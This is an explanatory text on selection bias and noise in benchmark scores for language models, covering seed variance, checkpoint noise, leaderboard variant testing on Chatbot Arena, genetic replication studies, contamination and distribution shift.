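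Seed luck seems to have made a more real difference to the model in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026). They fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, using three seeds, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured. In the weak run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. A model that often leaves out the answer line would probably do badly on new items too, so keeping one of the better checkpoints is a real gain. Training again with the same recipe could still produce a bad run.

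Three runs give only a rough estimate of how large the seed's effect usually is. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. If the true standard deviation is 4.4 points, detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes with 90% probability would take about 11 runs of each.

### Measurements in language models

Training a large model repeatedly is expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a way to estimate seed noise from a single run. They trained ten models of about 1 billion parameters with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also tended to vary more between the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). A team that can train only once can therefore tell which benchmarks are likely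 to be sensitive to the seed, though not exactly how sensitive.

The table gives the standard deviation over the last 30 checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models, as a percentage of the average score.

| Benchmark | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions) | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
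| HumanEval (programming) | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition math) | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

A figure of 2.4% means about 1.4 points for a model that averages 60%. The math and programming scores vary most, especially in small models, which answer few of those questions correctly. All the checkpoints answered the same items, so these figures mix real changes in the weights with noise specific to the items. In the fine-tuning runs that Chang and colleagues studied, the best checkpoint typically scored 3.5 points above the worst, but choosing a checkpoint by its score gained almost nothing on new items.

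*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) subtracts the noise due to a limited validation set and finds up to three times as much variation between seeds at high learning rates or small batch sizes. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimates how reliably the measured effects of recipe changes are reproduced with new seeds. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.80 for the composition of the training data but only 0.20, not significantly different from zero, for its arrangement. A single run can therefore be informative about a change in composition even though it is nearly useless for judging a change in arrangement.

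Decoding noise is the easiest part of a winner's luck to reduce. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points when nine models repeated small math tests 20 times. The largest figures are probably ranges rather than standard deviations, because a score from independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) averages 32 answers per problem, which reduces the standard deviation between repeats to between 0.7 and 1.2 points on a 30-problem test. But the choice of problems could still give a score near 45% on that test a standard error of up to 9 points.

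### Candidates that nobody reported

The corrections in earlier sections use the number of candidates, the losing scores, or both. An outsider reading a public leaderboard may have neither.

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in the month before it released Llama 4. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the site.

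To see how much a second attempt could help, researchers submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies received ratings of 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals extended roughly 21 points either side, implying a standard error of about 11 points. Two identical copies should therefore differ by about 12 points on average, so the 17-point gap is ordinary noise, which a developer can exploit by submitting more than once.

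How much it could gain depends on K. If the variants are equally good and each has that standard error, the best of two would be overrated by about 6 points on average, the best of ten by about 16, and the best of 27 by about 21. A reader who doesn't know K can instead work out how many hidden variants would explain a given lead, which is about eight for a lead of 15 points. These figures assume that each variant received as many votes as the Cohere copies did.

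Singh and colleagues' simulation gives larger gains but is a less useful estimate of luck. The simulated variants differed in true strength, so part of the gain came from finding a better model. The paper also reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from testing ten. LMArena, the company that ran Chatbot Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers in the original plot had nothing to do with the site.

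The company also said that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so that developers can't just report their highest score. The programmer Simon Willison replied that this misses the point, because a developer can release whichever variant scored highest. He is right about the incentive, but whether the published rating is biased depends on which votes it includes. If it used only votes cast after the developer chose a variant, the luck in the earlier votes would disappear, as it does with held-out items. Under its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) posts a pre-release score on the leaderboard at launch as preliminary, so the first rating readers see can still include that luck.

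There are many unseen candidates. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models. The company told The Decoder that it tries to meet all testing requests within its capacity. Equal access to testing would make the competition fairer without making the winning scores more accurate.

Shrinkage and resampling can't make up for the missing scores, but a fresh test of the released model doesn't require them. Singh and colleagues recommend that the site limit how many variants a developer can test at once and publish every variant's score, which would give readers K and the losing scores.

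### When corrected genetic results replicate

Geneticists have tested whether a correction for selection predicts results in new data, and the outcome depended on how well researchers had reported their studies. Palmer and Pe’er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner’s Curse explains replication variability in quantitative trait*, collected 332 papers that reported both findings on measurable traits, such as height, and attempts to replicate them. Only 100 gave enough information to analyze, covering 1,652 separate regions of the genome.

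Palmer and Pe'er calculated each region's chance of replicating from its estimated effect and the size of the follow-up sample. They did this with the original estimates and again after correcting them for the significance threshold.

| | Regions tested | Predicted without correction | Predicted with correction | Actually replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 papers | 1,652 | 1,498 | 888 | 793 |
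| 39 papers that met both conditions below | 707 | – | 458 | 457 |

The correction removed most of the gap, but the full set still replicated less often than predicted. Two problems explained the rest. In 13 papers, the follow-up sample had a different continental ancestry from the first. In 48 others, researchers reported only the maximum sample size, although many people were missing data for some variants, so the follow-up was less likely to succeed than it seemed.

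The 39 papers without either problem replicated almost exactly as predicted. They make up 12% of the original 332, mainly because most papers reported too little to be checked. The match is also between predicted and observed totals, where errors in individual effects can cancel. The correction was a form of conditional likelihood, which did poorly on individual effects in Forde and colleagues' comparison.

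Ancestry matters because linkage disequilibrium, the correlation between nearby variants, differs between populations. A variant that is only near the one affecting the trait can therefore have a weaker association in another population. The regions with the best chance of replicating fell furthest short of prediction when ancestry differed. Selection inflates strong effects the least, so a better selection correction would not have fixed this shortfall.

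For benchmarks, a wrong count of items or candidates is like an inflated sample size, and a test that doesn't resemble the model's actual use is like a difference in ancestry.

### Contamination and shift

Contamination means that test items, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 70%, but it has memorized the answers to 50 of the 500 items. Its expected score is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 100 = 73%. The extra 3 points come back in every resample, every repeated evaluation and every new training run on the same data, so they are not luck. Splitting the items doesn't remove them, because the held-out half contains memorized items too.

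Shrinkage can make the error from contamination worse. A contaminated model appears to differ from the others in ability, which raises the estimated true spread and so reduces the correction for every model. If all 20 checkpoints trained on the same leaked items, their scores are inflated by roughly the same amount, which barely affects the choice among them, but the reported score is still wrong. The team needs new test items that could not have been in the training data. Checking for leaks is less reliable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that standard checks missed contamination that had inflated scores on translated benchmarks.

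Shift means that the benchmark contains different kinds of questions from the ones users ask. The score may be accurate for the benchmark's population of questions, with no memorized answers or selection bias, and still be wrong for users. Singh and colleagues found that increasing the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a test of similar prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%, a real improvement that came with limited benefits on other tasks.

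A shift in the data also affects which candidate is best. Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers that were almost equally good on ordinary photographs, where the estimated true spread was 0.03 points. On sketches of the same kinds of objects, the spread was 0.26 points. Scores on photographs would have given a team almost no basis for choosing among the classifiers, even though some were clearly better on sketches.

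Sometimes the tested model is not the one people get. Meta's entry on Chatbot Arena in April 2025 was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Arena said Meta should have made clear that it had customized this version for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025), and then added the public version separately. Under its 2026 policy, Arena requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical, and removes a model if they differ. That rule ensures that the rating belongs to the right model, but a company that wants to know how the model handles its customers' questions still has to test it on a sample of those questions.
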